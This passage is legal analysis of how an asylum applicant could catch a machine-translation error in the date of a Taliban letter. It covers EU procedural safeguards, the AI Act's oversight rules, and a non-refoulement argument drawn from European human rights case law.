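The interview is the best chance to find the error. If the official asks why the letter is dated May, the farmer can say that it isn't, and the interpreter can read the date from the original in a few seconds. Article 12 gives applicants an opportunity to explain contradictions "in his or her statements". A letter from the Taliban is not the farmer's statement, so an authority could argue that it didn't have to ask about the date. The text allows this reading, although it would be a very narrow one for a rule about fairness.

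If the official doesn't ask, the safeguards in Article 14 will not help. The transcript correctly records the farmer saying August, so he has nothing to correct in it, and the recording would only confirm it. The error is in the translation of the letter, and his right to comment on incorrect translations covers the record of his interview, not the documents in his file.

His next chance comes with the refusal. According to the University of Liège's (2026) summary of Article 36, it must be in writing and give reasons in fact and law. The authority must also inform him of the decision in a language he understands or can reasonably be expected to understand. If the reasons mention 20 May, anyone who reads Pashto can compare that date with his copy of the letter. If they mention only "inconsistent documents", he may never learn which date the official meant. He can ask for free legal help with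 the appeal, but a state may refuse it if, for example, the appeal has no real prospect of success, and an unnoticed wrong date could make a good appeal look hopeless.

An applicant also needs time to find someone who can read both versions. In *Y.N. v Slovenia*, the EUAA reports, the EU's Court of Justice held that a three-day appeal limit that included a weekend and a public holiday violated the right to an effective remedy because the applicant could not arrange interpreting in that time. An applicant who has to check a machine translation has the same practical problem, although the case was not about software.

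High-risk status would help the farmer most if the overseer could read Pashto or had to consult someone who could, because the overseer might then correct the error before the interview. Notice could also help, but only if it stated that software had translated this particular letter, so that the farmer's adviser would know to check the translation. Article 26 does not clearly require that much detail.

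### The duty not to return people to persecution

Johari argues that states need safeguards now, whatever the AI Act's timetable. The argument rests on *non-refoulement*, the duty in Article 33 of the 1951 Refugee Convention not to return people to places where they face persecution. A state can fulfil that duty only if it can identify who needs protection, which requires an accurate record of what each applicant said and experienced. Johari concludes that the state must disclose what its AI tools produce, so that applicants can correct errors, and must use tools trained on data that represents them.

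Human rights courts have long treated poor procedure as a danger in itself. In *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights found violations because Greece's asylum system exposed an Afghan man to expulsion without a serious examination of his claim. The court listed a shortage of interpreters among the system's failings. The UN Human Rights Committee has also called on states to give people who fear for their lives access to a procedure that can protect them.

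The argument is strongest on accuracy. If Austria sends the farmer back because its own software got a date wrong, it can hardly defend itself by saying that the AI Act does not apply until December 2027. The European Commission also accepts that an AI tool must respect non-refoulement and asylum procedure rules as well as the AI Act.

A duty to disclose machine translation is harder to derive from the case law. None of the judgments Johari cites concerned AI, and *M.S.S.* concerned an asylum system with many serious defects, so a government could argue that one bad translation is different if the applicant has a lawyer and a full appeal. *De Souza Ribeiro v. France* (2012), which Johari cites for the rule that remedies must work in practice, concerned a Brazilian man's private and family life, not a claim of persecution. Still, its reasoning fits an appeal in which nobody has told the applicant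 about the machine translation.

The demand for representative training data is the weakest part of the argument. The duty not to return people to danger concerns the result, so a state could meet it with a mediocre translation program and a bilingual reader who corrects the sentences that matter. Better training data would reduce errors, but an official would still need another way to check whether a particular letter was dated May or August.

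An appeal court could help the farmer without settling any of this. He could file his copy of the letter with a new human translation and ask the judges to reconsider the finding about the date. The non-refoulement argument would matter more if the authority refused to look at the original, or removed him before a court could do so.
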